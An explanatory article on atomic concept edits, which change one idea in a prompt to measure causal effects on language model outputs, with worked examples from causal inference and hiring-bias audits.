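# Atomic concept edits to prompts: changing one concept at a time to find out what a language model responds to

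## What an atomic concept edit is

An atomic concept edit is a change to a prompt (the text given to a language model or image generator) that adds, removes or replaces one idea and leaves the rest alone. To find out what a model responds to, researchers run it on the prompt before the edit (the base prompt) and after it (the edited prompt), then attribute any difference in the results to the changed idea. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the model, so it also works on commercial systems that outsiders can only query.

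Suppose someone wants to know how the parent's gender affects the picture an image generator draws from the prompt "a man and his son playing frisbee in a park". Replacing only "man" with "woman" gives "a woman and his son". The boy now seems to be the son of a man the prompt never mentions, and the woman may not be related to the boy, so the edit has also changed who is in the scene and how they are related. Changing the gender alone requires changing two words, "man" to "woman" and "his" to "her".

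The example comes from *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the edits under this name. A concept here is a single idea that a person can name and a prompt can express, such as an object, a mood, an applicant's gender or a limit on the answer's length.

### The three operations

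For any prompt $x$, Kalibhat and colleagues define two sets of concepts. The explicit concepts, $C_x$, are those already in the prompt: "man", "son" and "frisbee" in the example. The implicit concepts, $C'_x$, are those the prompt leaves out but could include, such as the time of day or the age of the son. An edit then takes one of three forms:

- remove(c) takes a concept $c$ in $C_x$ out of the prompt.
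- add(c) works a concept $c$ in $C'_x$ into the prompt.
- replace(c, c′) puts a concept $c'$ from $C'_x$ in the place of a concept $c$ from $C_x$.

A concept can be an attribute or a relation as well as an object. In "a white rabbit eating a carrot", "white" is an attribute of the rabbit and "eating" is a relation between the rabbit and the carrot, and an edit can target either one. An implicit attribute must attach to something already in the prompt or to the prompt as a whole, as a mood or an image style does. "Atomic" means that a concept may not mix several independent ideas and that each edit may target only one concept, so adding two ideas takes two edits.

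The set notation is a bit loose, because $C'_x$ contains both "time of day", which is a question the prompt leaves open, and "woman", which is an answer to such a question. It is tidier to treat each concept as a variable with several possible values, one of which is "not mentioned". Replacing then changes the variable from one stated value to another, adding changes it from "not mentioned" to a stated value, and removing changes it back. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a collection of restaurant reviews that people edited by hand, had already coded concepts this way. For example, a review's verdict on the food is positive, negative or unknown. The formulas further down need concepts in this form.

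It can also be hard to tell whether an edit changes only one concept. For the prompt "A sheep in a grassy field", Kalibhat and colleagues suggest edits such as "Replace sheep with goat", "Set the color of the sheep as black" and "Remove field". The first two each clearly change one concept. Removing the field also removes the grass, because "grassy" describes the field. Whether that counts as one concept or two depends on how finely one divides the prompt.

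### Target model, editor model and autorater

The model under study is called the target model. In recent work, a language model called the editor model usually writes the edited prompts. The editor and target can be different models or the same one. Kalibhat and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the edits for every target in their experiments, including OpenAI's GPT-5, several image generators and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself.

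The last component is the autorater, a program or model that scores the target model's output. Kalibhat and colleagues define it as a function $f$ that maps each output to 1 or 0, where 1 marks the outcome the experimenter is looking for, even if that outcome is a failure by the model. For one task, the autorater simply counted the words in the answer and gave a 1 to anything under 50. For another, a model judged whether an image matched its prompt, and a mismatch scored 1 because the aim was to find edits that break the match.

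The choice of autorater also determines what counts as an effect. If an edit changes a question about apples to one about pineapples, nearly every sentence of the answer may change. But if both answers are longer than 50 words, the word-count autorater scores both 0, so the measured effect is zero.

### Why an edit supports a causal claim

Researchers can also study a concept without editing prompts, by comparing a model's average score on existing prompts that express the concept with its average score on those that don't. This can mismeasure the concept's effect, because texts that differ in one concept tend to differ in others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model, which grades replies, and whose grades developers use to train language models. If the angry replies in a dataset also contain more typos, the difference in average grade between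 angry and friendly replies combines the effects of anger and typos. That difference can be large even if anger has no effect on the grades.

The size of the error is easiest to see when the true answer is known. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, made images of single red or green bars and trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 40% of the vertical ones. When the researchers changed only the colour of each bar, the classifier's score changed by 0.00 on average, because it had learned to ignore colour. Comparing its scores on the red and green images instead gave an estimated effect of 0.21.

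That 0.21 is about what we should expect from the dataset alone. It has equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, and 60% of the red images show a horizontal bar, compared with 40% of the green ones. A classifier that is always right will therefore score the two groups 0.20 apart without using colour. In a more lopsided dataset, where 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier did use colour. The true effect was 0.58, but the comparison gave 1.00.

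The gap also appears outside toy data. Reber and colleagues tested several high-ranking reward models and found that plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting the replies did, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known tendency to score long answers higher may be mainly an artefact of the comparison. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the result shows only that the two methods disagree, and the coloured bars are better evidence in favour of the edits.

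In existing text, whatever led a writer to include a concept may also have shaped the rest of the text. In an edited prompt, the experimenter sets the concept, so the rest of the text doesn't vary with it. Statisticians express this distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator. The expression $\mathbb{E}[f \mid C=1]$ is the average score among texts that happen to have the concept $C$, and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)]$ is the average score when someone has put the concept there.

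Language models are in one respect easier to study than people, because a researcher can run the same model on the original and the edited prompt and see both outcomes. A doctor who gives a patient a drug never learns how that patient would have fared without it. The difficulty is writing an edited prompt that differs in only one concept. Goyal and colleagues explicitly assume that one can "intervene atomically" on one concept while the others stay the same, and they note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, a sheep cannot become all black and stay all white. Every causal claim from a concept edit depends on this assumption, which is much harder to satisfy in ordinary prose than with coloured bars.

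### The average and the individual effect

A concept effect can describe a model's behaviour over many prompts or its behaviour on a single one. Write $f(x)$ for the score of the target model's response to prompt $x$, so that $f$ now covers the model and the autorater together, and let the concept $C$ change from value $c$ to value $c'$. Goyal and colleagues defined the average effect for images. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, carry it over to text. Let $m(v)$ be the mean score once someone has set the concept to the value $v$:

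$$m(v) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=v)]$$

The average effect is then

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = m(c') - m(c)$$

This quantity is the mean score over a population of prompts with the concept set to $c'$ in every prompt, minus the mean score over the same population with the concept set to $c$.

The individual effect concerns one prompt:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = m_\varepsilon(c') - f(x)$$

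Here $\varepsilon$ represents the background circumstances that produced $x$. For a restaurant review, Abraham and colleagues take these to be one diner's situation on one visit. The term $m_\varepsilon(c')$ is the mean score over only those texts that the same circumstances could have produced with the concept set to $c'$. It is a mean because the same circumstances could have led to more than one wording. The formula compares the actual text's score with the score expected under the same circumstances with the concept changed.

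Both are theoretical quantities, since nobody can list every prompt or every wording. In practice one writes a single edited prompt $\tilde{x}$ and estimates the individual effect as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

The estimate of the average effect is the mean of such differences over a dataset. Abraham and colleagues average over the pairs that start at $c$ and end at $c'$. Toker and colleagues take every text in the dataset, whatever value it starts with, and compare a version set to $c'$ with a version set to $c$. The two averages can differ if the model responds differently to texts that start at $c$ than to the others.

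If the autorater gives only 0 or 1 and the target model responds once to each prompt, the individual effect is −1, 0 or 1, and the average effect is the change in the success rate. In an invented example, a target model answers 5 out of 100 how-to questions in under 50 words, and 80 after an edit adds a length limit. The average effect of the length limit is 0.75.

An average can mislead when individual effects point in opposite directions. If changing an applicant's gender turns ten rejections into offers and ten offers into rejections, the average effect is zero even though gender changed the decision for twenty people. The average is useful to a regulator checking whether a model favours men, but a rejected applicant who asks whether a man with the same CV would have got the job needs the individual effect.

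Kalibhat and colleagues collect slightly different data from either. For each edit, they record the edited prompt's score, $f(\tilde{x})$, without subtracting the base prompt's score. This equals the individual effect only when the base prompt scores 0. When the base prompt already scores 1, an edit that doesn't change the score is recorded as 1, just like a successful edit.

### Other ways to probe a model

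Several other methods resemble concept edits. A common way to score each word's importance is to remove it from the prompt. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) points out that this often disrupts the grammar and makes the output erratic. A concept edit, by contrast, leaves a complete sentence. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) starts from an output and searches for any minimal set of words whose masking pushes the output's score past a threshold. In "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the search finds "horrible". A concept edit starts from an idea chosen in advance and measures its effect, even if there is none. Researchers can also leave the prompt as it is and change the model's internal activations. Activation patching, described in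 *PatchLens* (2026), copies in activations from a run on another prompt, while activation steering, covered in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), pushes activations in a chosen direction. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

### Where the idea came from

The causal half of the idea comes from Goyal and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers. They wrote that the ideal way to measure the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier that recognises doctors would be to replace each male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They had no good tool for making such edits, so they approximated them with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and generates new ones. They trained it to take the concept as a separate input, so they could flip that input and check the classifier's output on the new image.

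The method worked unevenly. In one test, they pasted an object into 99% of a set of bathroom photographs and 1% of a set of shower photographs, so they knew that the object's true effect on the classifier was 0.694. Plain comparison gave an estimate of 0.841. Pairs of images that the network generated from scratch came closer, at 0.651. The other variant started from a real photograph and flipped the concept, much as one edits an existing prompt, and gave only 0.345.

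The other half, dividing a prompt into concepts that one can edit separately, comes from work on image prompts. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wanted an assistant that asks users about details they left out. A language model turns the prompt into a "belief graph", whose nodes are entities with their attributes and whose edges are the relations between them. Entities can be explicit in the prompt, implicit, or part of the background, like the location or the style of the image. Each has a probability of appearing and an importance score. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 35% chance of a fork and a 9% chance that the cuisine is American. The assistant can then ask which cuisine the user has in mind, or the user can edit the graph directly. The probabilities are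 the assistant's estimates of what the user wants, not of what the image generator would draw from the original prompt.

Kalibhat and colleagues kept the split between explicit and implicit concepts and extended it to prompts for text as well as images. Several of them also worked on the belief-graph paper, and one of those, Been Kim, worked on the 2019 paper too. Their definition of an edit does not involve probabilities. The larger change is that they edit prompts to learn about the model, whereas a user edits a belief graph to get the picture they want. They condense the results of many edits into a learned constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of edit that do and do not change a given model's behaviour.

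## Deciding which effect to measure

The individual effect compares a prompt's score with the score expected if one concept had been different. That leaves open what else would have been different too. Suppose an employer has a language model score job applications out of 100, and one CV comes from Daniel, an engineer with ten years of unbroken work. To find the effect of his gender, one could change his name to Emily and leave everything else alone. But a woman with Daniel's start in life might have chosen another degree or taken two years off to raise a child, and her CV would then differ in more than the name. Here are some invented scores:

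| | Unbroken work history | Two-year career break |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 70 | 55 |
| Emily | 68 | 60 |

### Total and isolated effects

Suppose Daniel would have taken a career break if he were a woman. The CV with a woman's name and the break scores 60, and his scores 70, so the total effect of gender is −10. A total effect includes the effects of anything else that would change as a result of changing the concept. An isolated effect is measured by changing only the name and keeping the rest of the text the same, which here gives −2. The isolated effect depends on what the rest of the CV contains. For example, if Daniel's CV had already shown a career break, the same change of name would have added 5 points.

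Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses hiring to show why someone might want one effect rather than the other. In a discrimination case, an employer has to show that sex doesn't directly influence the decision, even though it may have affected the applicant's qualifications. He quotes a 1996 American ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Answering that question requires an isolated effect, while predicting how many women the system will hire requires the total effect.

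In Pearl's medical example, a drug's measured effect can depend on the level at which aspirin is held fixed. The drug causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug then does nothing if we hold aspirin at zero, the amount the patient takes without the drug, but it works if we hold aspirin at a normal dose. Pearl calls the effect at the patient's own no-drug level the natural direct effect, and the effect at a level the experimenter picks a controlled direct effect. In the table, −2 is the natural direct effect for Daniel, and +5 is the controlled direct effect with the career break.

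The indirect effect is the change when Daniel keeps his name but is given the break that Emily would have taken, and it is −15 points. The −2 and the −15 don't add up to the total of −10 because Daniel loses more points for the break than Emily does.

Pearl points out that natural direct effects are hard to measure in people, since one would have to test the same patients both with and without the drug. They are easy to measure in a language model. Daniel's CV already lists his work history, so one edit and two queries are enough. The total effect is harder to measure because it requires a view about how gender shapes careers, which the prompt doesn't include.

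Toker and colleagues got around this by writing the causal rules themselves and generating test CVs from them. In those CVs, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. When gender is edited, these concepts are mediators, meaning that gender influences them, and they have to change too if one wants to measure the total effect. Confounders, which influence the edited concept and also show up elsewhere in the text, have to stay fixed. Gender is a confounder when the edited concept is education.

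Toker and colleagues gave an editor model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, four kinds of instruction, ranging from only the change to make to a full list of mediators and confounders. They recommend the full list, but in their table its average error was 0.57, against 0.54 for telling the editor to keep every other concept fixed, even though the reference answers were total effects. The comparison covers one dataset and three small models, so the gap may be noise. Still, letting the editor change the mediators seems to help little when it has to guess how they would change.

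*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects to causal diagrams of discrimination because they treat a person's sex as one trait, separate from the things it causes, such as the university department a student applies to. Drawing such a diagram requires a theory of where the category ends and its effects begin. Anyone editing a CV faces the same problem. If Emily captained a women's rugby team, experimenters have to decide whether that is part of her gender or a result of it. Two experimenters who decide differently will measure different things under the same name.

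### Isolated effects in existing text

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the isolated effect a formal definition. They split a text $X$ into focal language $a(X)$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and non-focal language $a^c(X)$, which is everything else. $Y$ is a reader's response. Their readers are mostly people, but the definition works equally well for a model:

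$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P^*}\big[\,Y(1, a^c) - Y(0, a^c)\,\big]$$

The average also runs over readers. $P^*$ is a chosen mix of surrounding texts, and it must be the same with and without the concept. The natural effect instead compares texts with and without the concept in their usual surroundings. Funny film scripts tend to be more optimistic, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of optimism.

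If the CV example has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the men and 40% of the women have career breaks, the men average 68.5 and the women 64.8, so the natural effect is −3.7. For the isolated effect, both groups need the same share of breaks. The effect is −0.25 with the whole dataset's share (25%), −1.3 with the men's (10%) and +0.8 with the women's (40%), so even its sign depends on which share is used for the same model.

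Lin and colleagues offer two convenient choices of $P^*$: the surroundings found in the whole dataset, or those found in the texts that have the concept. Their natural effect differs from both the total effect and Pearl's natural direct effect, which is a kind of isolated effect. The −3.7 would be a total effect only if gender accounted for the whole difference in career breaks. If the women in the dataset came from an industry with more layoffs, the natural effect would include the effect of those layoffs too.

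Their method edits nothing. It takes existing texts and adjusts for the differences between them, in two ways. A classifier estimates $p$, the probability that a text has the concept given everything else in it. When $P^*$ is the whole dataset, a text with the concept gets a weight $\gamma$ of $1/p$, and a text without it gets $-1/(1-p)$. In the example, only a fifth of the CVs with career breaks belong to men, so each of those men counts five times. A second model, $g$, predicts the response from the concept and the surroundings. The estimate combines them:

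$$\hat\tau = \text{mean}_{P^*}\big[g(1,a^c) - g(0,a^c)\big] + \text{mean}_{\text{data}}\big[\gamma\,(Y - g(a,a^c))\big]$$

The second term uses the weights to correct the errors of $g$. The estimate is right on average if either $g$ or the weights are right.

The method requires three assumptions. Consistency means that the response a reader gave is the response to the text as the analysis describes it. No unmeasured confounding means that nothing outside the text affects both the concept and the response. Researchers can ensure this by assigning texts to readers at random. Overlap means that any surrounding text could occur both with and without the concept, so the probability $p$ of the concept given that text satisfies $0 < p < 1$. If every CV that mentions a women's rugby team belongs to a woman, researchers can't learn from the data how the model would treat a man with that CV.

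Lin and colleagues consider consistency the hardest to meet, because researchers can't include the whole of $a^c(X)$ in a statistical model. Describing a text fully would take a practically unlimited number of variables. Researchers have to use a summary instead, such as counts of word categories or an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model uses to represent a sentence. Anything the summary leaves out can bias the estimate, a problem called omitted-variable bias.

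A richer summary isn't always better, and two quantities show why:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g)^2\big], \qquad \nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^2\big]$$

The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures fidelity, or how well the summary predicts responses, and $\nu^2$ measures overlap. Lower is better for both. Adding detail to the summary usually lowers $\sigma^2$, but it also makes it easier to guess from the surroundings whether the concept is present. This pushes $p$, the probability that the concept is present, towards 0 or 1 and inflates the weights. If $p$ is 0.5 everywhere, $\nu^2$ is 4. If $p$ is 0.01 everywhere, $\nu^2$ is about 101, and the result depends on a handful of unusual texts.

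Both quantities enter the bound on the bias:

$$|\hat\tau - \tau^*| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the effect one would get from the summary with unlimited data, so the bound does not account for sampling error. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are the analyst's guesses at how much the missing information would add to predicting the response and the weights. Suppose the estimate is 0.10, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 2. If $C_Y C_D$ is 0.1, the true effect lies between 0.06 and 0.14. The true effect has the same sign as the estimate as long as $C_Y C_D$ stays below $0.10/(0.2 \times 2) = 0.25$. Lin and colleagues call this ratio, $|\hat\tau/(\sigma\nu)|$, the robustness value. But nobody can observe $C_Y$ and $C_D$. The best an analyst can do is delete information known to matter and measure how much explanatory power is lost.

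They tested the method on Amazon reviews, with a simulated count of "helpful" votes that depended on ten word categories. As the summary expanded from covering two of the remaining categories to covering all nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects. Fidelity improved, and overlap got worse but not by enough to matter.

The other test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the reference. Most summaries gave an effect in the same direction as the trial's, and the closest estimate came from a set of word categories scored with the help of embeddings. One high-dimensional embedding had by far the highest $\nu^2$, and compressing it to 200 dimensions brought its estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. But the confidence interval of every estimate included zero, so this test can't show that the method would detect a real effect.

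A perfect edit makes most of this unnecessary, because the surrounding text is the same in both prompts and there is no need to summarise it or find a matching text. The analyst still has to choose $P^*$, by choosing the base prompts. The overlap problem also remains, but it is harder to notice. With existing texts, a huge $\nu^2$ is a sign that some combination almost never occurs. An editor model will write the CV of a man who captained a women's rugby team, and the target model will score it, without any such sign that the combination is rare.

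### Adding, removing and replacing

An experimenter can remove a concept from prompts that have it or add it to prompts that lack it. Reber and colleagues define the average effect on the treated, for texts that already have the concept, and the average effect on the untreated, for texts that don't. Both subtract the score without the concept from the score with it, so they would be equal if adding the concept changed the score by the same amount as removing it, in the opposite direction. Using a procedure that rewrites each text twice to cancel unintended changes from the rewriting, they found that the two effects can differ substantially for the same reward model.

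They suggest that reward models may react more strongly to losses than to gains, as people tend to. That seems unlikely for a model that grades one reply at a time, since its input doesn't show which version came first. For any single pair of texts, the difference in score is the same size in both directions. A simpler explanation is that the two averages cover different texts.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts contain a length limit. Users probably added it to questions that tend to get long answers, so removing it lowers the rate of short answers by 0.8. Many of the other 900 prompts are simple questions that get short answers anyway, so adding the limit raises the rate by only 0.3. The average effect over all 1,000 prompts is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.35$, which matches the effect in neither group.

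Removing and adding also correspond to two standard ideas in causal theory, which *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines for a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$ that are each 0 or 1:

$$PN = \Pr(Y_{X \leftarrow 0} = 0 \mid X=1, Y=1)$$

$$PS = \Pr(Y_{X \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid X=0, Y=0)$$

The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the chance that the outcome would disappear without the cause, in cases where both are present. The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome, in cases where both are absent. Without extra assumptions, a causal model of this type usually gives only a range for each. If a language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one can measure both by editing the prompts and counting how often the outcome changes.

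*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) applies necessity and sufficiency to words in a text and defines both relative to the surrounding words, because the same word can have different effects in different contexts. For example, removing "not" from "the film was not good" makes the review positive, but adding it to "the film was bad" also makes the review more positive. The paper counts a feature as genuine only if it is sufficient in every context, but concedes that this may be too strict, since context can arguably change the effect of any feature.

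To simulate the absence of a word, the same paper uses a language model to fill the gap with something else, which is closer to replacing the word than removing it. The difference matters for a concept like gender. Suppose Daniel's CV scores 61 with no name on it, perhaps because it now looks incomplete. Removing "Daniel" lowers the score by 9 points and removing "Emily" lowers it by 7, but neither figure is an effect of gender. Replacing "Daniel" with "Emily" gives the −2 directly. Toker and colleagues had the same problem when they tested a method that erases a concept from a model's internal activations. They used it only on descriptions of illness, where a symptom can be absent, because gender has no comparable "absent" value.

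### Which prompts the average covers

An average effect depends on the population it is averaged over. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is unusually explicit about its population. It compares 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for names that signal a Black or a white applicant, across 6,006 entry-level US job postings. The postings match the mix of Fortune 500 firms in an earlier study of human employers. This design therefore measures an isolated effect for entry-level jobs at large companies, which may not hold for senior jobs or small firms.

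Such limits matter because the wording of the job posting can change the effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the postings, which most hiring audits keep fixed. For gender, it compared assertive, achievement-centred words with words about cooperation and care. For race, it compared inclusive language with coded exclusion. The amount of bias the models showed depended on the posting's style, so an average over postings of one style can miss a bias that appears with the other.

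The groups being compared also have to cover the same population. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of model decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, found that models appeared to treat demographic groups differently under two versions of the hiring instructions, but the apparent difference came from the quality of the groups' applications. Showing every application under every group label guarantees that application quality is the same across groups.

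Kalibhat and colleagues' success rate is an average over a set of starting prompts, such as 100 how-to questions, and whatever edits the editor model proposes for them. If the rate goes up after the editor receives a learned constitution, it's because the editor is proposing edits that work more often, not because the target model has become more sensitive to any concept.

### Combinations of concepts

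Editing one concept at a time can miss a cause altogether. Imagine a model that tells users to see a doctor if they mention either a pregnancy or a heart condition. Someone who has both asks whether a sauna is safe. The autorater gives a 1 if the answer recommends a doctor:

| | Heart condition mentioned | Heart condition not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy mentioned | 1 | 1 |
| Pregnancy not mentioned | 1 | 0 |

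The pregnancy and the heart condition together fully explain the response to this user's prompt, but removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so each edit shows an effect of zero. Adding either one to the bare question about saunas changes the score from 0 to 1, so the same concepts seem to matter when we start from the bare question and not when we start from the full prompt.

A factorial design avoids this by running every combination. Write $f(p,h)$ for the score, with $p$ and $h$ equal to 1 if the prompt mentions the pregnancy and the heart condition. The main effect of the pregnancy is its average effect over both values of $h$, here $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$. The interaction measures how much one concept changes the effect of the other:

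$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0) = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$$

If the effects added up, the interaction would be zero. A negative value here means the concepts are redundant. Now suppose the model recommends a doctor only if the user mentions both conditions. Removing either one from the full prompt then has an effect of 1, and adding either one to the bare question has no effect. The main effects are still 0.5 each, so only the interaction, which is now +1, distinguishes the two models.

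Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, ran a large experiment of this kind on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They combined 10,800 freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions and had the model score each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a 10-point scale. Compared with a male European name, a female European name changed the score by 0.002 on average, and an Arabic male name changed it by 0.001. Neither effect was statistically significant.

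The effect of an Arabic name varied with the candidate's other attributes. When everything else matched the project, the penalty for an Arabic name was 0.026 points. For candidates with Arabic names, the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller, and the penalty for having no track record on the platform was 0.068 points larger. These opposing differences largely cancelled out in the average.

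Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, but the effects are too small to support so strong a claim. Too little experience cost the reference candidate 2.25 points, so a difference of 0.071 is about 3% of that penalty. A formula that adds up the separate effects explained 90% of the variation in scores. Demographic attributes mattered more in a preliminary test where the model ranked candidates against each other, so the scores may not capture their full effect.

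The design also sacrifices some realism. About 90% of the platform's full-stack developers, the occupation in the main test, have male first names, but the design gives each of its three name groups equal weight. Hoffmann and colleagues accept this because breaking the usual links between attributes lets them separate the effects.

The other obstacle is the number of prompts. Ten concepts with two values each make 1,024 combinations. Testing only the original prompt, the ten single removals and the 45 paired removals takes 56 prompts, and would be enough to solve the sauna case. It would still miss the effect of three concepts when any one of them can trigger the response, because removing two leaves the third.

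Kalibhat and colleagues apply up to four edits in sequence and stop when one succeeds. This can reach combinations that no single edit would, but they don't test the later edits without the earlier ones. They also optimise the constitution on single edits and leave the study of whole sequences to future work. If two edits work only together, the effect may be attributed in the constitution to whichever came second.

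## Finding the concepts and writing the edits

After choosing an effect, the experimenter needs edited prompts. A careful person could list the ideas in a prompt like "Write a short birthday poem for my grandmother, who loves gardening" and write a dozen edits in a few minutes. Doing the same for hundreds of prompts would take days, so researchers in recent studies have an editor model do most of the writing and put their own effort into its instructions.

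### Listing concepts and proposing edits

Kalibhat and colleagues describe three stages, in which the editor model splits the prompt into concepts, proposes edits for each concept, and applies an edit to produce the new prompt. In their published instructions, a single call to the editor covers all three. The editor receives the prompt and a short description of the task, such as "force the model to adhere to a word count constraint", and returns a list of concepts with several edits under each. Every edit has a type (add, remove or replace), a one-line instruction in fixed wording, and the full text of the edited prompt.

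For the birthday poem, the explicit concepts are the short length, the birthday, the poem, the grandmother and her love of gardening. Implicit concepts might include the grandmother's age and the tone of the poem. Here is one edit of each type:

| Operation | One-line instruction | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Set the age of the grandmother as 90 | Write a short birthday poem for my 90-year-old grandmother, who loves gardening. |
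| Replace | Replace gardening with chess | Write a short birthday poem for my grandmother, who loves chess. |
| Remove | Remove short | Write a birthday poem for my grandmother, who loves gardening. |

Kalibhat and colleagues give the editor rules that define an atomic edit. Each edit can change only one concept, so "set the tone to warm and funny" has to become two edits. An added attribute must apply to something already in the prompt. The editor can't make the roses red because the prompt has no roses, and adding red roses would introduce two concepts at once.

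The editor must also change only what the one-line instruction names, apart from adjustments such as changing "his" to "her" in the frisbee prompt.

An edit can follow the fixed pattern "replace this concept with that one" and still change several things. Replacing "grandmother" with "grandfather" changes only the person's gender, but replacing "grandmother" with "best friend" removes the family tie and probably changes the person's age too. The editor model therefore has to account for what the nouns imply.

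Another rule is that edits should be exploratory and not aim "too directly" at the task. This makes sense if the goal is to learn what a model responds to, because an editor that proposed only the edits it predicted would work would mostly test its own guesses and produce few failures to compare with the successes. But the same instructions also ask for edits that "satisfy the given task", and this seems to have strongly influenced the editor's output. In the word-count task, its edits included many explicit length limits, such as "Set the word count to 200 words". Kalibhat and colleagues had at least hidden the autorater's 50-word threshold from the editor, so it couldn't aim at the exact target.

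The method samples two edits from each starting prompt, then two more from each edited prompt, and so on. The sequences run to three edits for the word-count and maths tasks and four for images, unless an edit succeeds or something fails first. With three rounds of edits, one starting prompt can lead to at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 edited prompts. After the first round, each new edit changes a prompt that has already been edited, so a second edit to the birthday poem prompt might show the effect of replacing gardening with chess in a poem for a 90-year-old.

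### Repairing edits to maths problems

The maths task needed a longer procedure. A starting problem looks like "a=1, b=2, c=a+b. What is c?", and the aim is to edit it so that the target model gets the answer wrong. An edit can also change the right answer, so the autorater recomputes it each time with SymPy, a program that solves equations symbolically. If SymPy can't parse the edited problem, the autorater has no right answer to compare with the model's, and the edit is wasted.

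This happened so often that Kalibhat and colleagues added two more calls to a language model. The first, Correct, takes the failed edits and tries to make the problems solvable. It returns only the ones it can fix, and the pipeline discards the rest. The second, Expand, makes up for the shortage of edits. It must add at least three new concepts and at least two new edits for each existing concept, while keeping the equation format and the final question.

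Suppose the editor adds a distractor, a variable that plays no part in the answer, by writing "a=1, b=2, c=a+b, d=twice b. What is c?" SymPy can't parse "twice b". The obvious repair is "d=2*b", which leaves the edit as intended. But Correct's instructions allow it to preserve "or even enhance" what is misleading about the problem, so it could also return "d=b**a", which adds an exponent. If the one-line instruction still mentions only a distractor, the analysis will attribute any effect of the exponent to the distractor. That would be a serious error because Kalibhat and colleagues draw separate conclusions about distractors and exponents.

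Expand also drops the rule about exploring. Its instructions call for ideas that are "laser-focused" on the task and encourage the editor to be "crazy". This is a sensible way to look for a model's weak points but a poor way to estimate how often an ordinary change to a maths problem causes an error, because the sample consists of changes the editor predicted would cause one.

Even with the repairs, the maths task yielded only about 400 valid edits, compared with about 1,200 for images and 2,500 for word counts. At 14 edits per problem, 100 starting problems could have given 1,400. Early stopping can't explain much of the shortfall, since only 10% to 23% of sequences succeeded when the editor had no learned constitution. Most of the missing edits were probably invalid. Similar losses are likely when editing computer code or database queries, because a small mistake can make the whole prompt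 unusable.

### Listing every concept and its values

Kalibhat and colleagues want edits that produce a particular result, but *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts that models cite in their explanations with the concepts that affect their answers. This meant measuring the effect of every concept in a question, including those that turned out to have none.

They applied their method to 30 questions from a benchmark for social bias and 30 from a medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o as the editor model. One of the bias questions describes two people at a café. Ivory Dorsey is laughing loudly and Salma Najafi is whispering, and the question is which of them was loud. The procedure runs as follows:

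1. GPT-4o lists the distinct pieces of information that could influence someone's answer. Here these are the names, the location and how loud each person was.
2. It gives each concept a broader category, such as identity, context or behaviour.
3. It states each concept's current value and suggests plausible alternatives. The café could become a library, and the two people could swap names or swap volumes.
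4. It writes a new version of the question for each change. The instructions for this step repeat the whole list of concepts, with "keep" next to all but one of them.

In the first step, Matton and colleagues tell GPT-4o not to judge which concepts *should* influence the answer. If it left out the names because they should be irrelevant, it would hide the kind of bias the benchmark is meant to reveal.

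Listing what to keep gives the editor more specific instructions than telling it to change nothing else. But the list includes only what GPT-4o identified, and it leaves out tone and word order. The method also starts from concepts already in the question, so it can't measure the effect of adding a new one.

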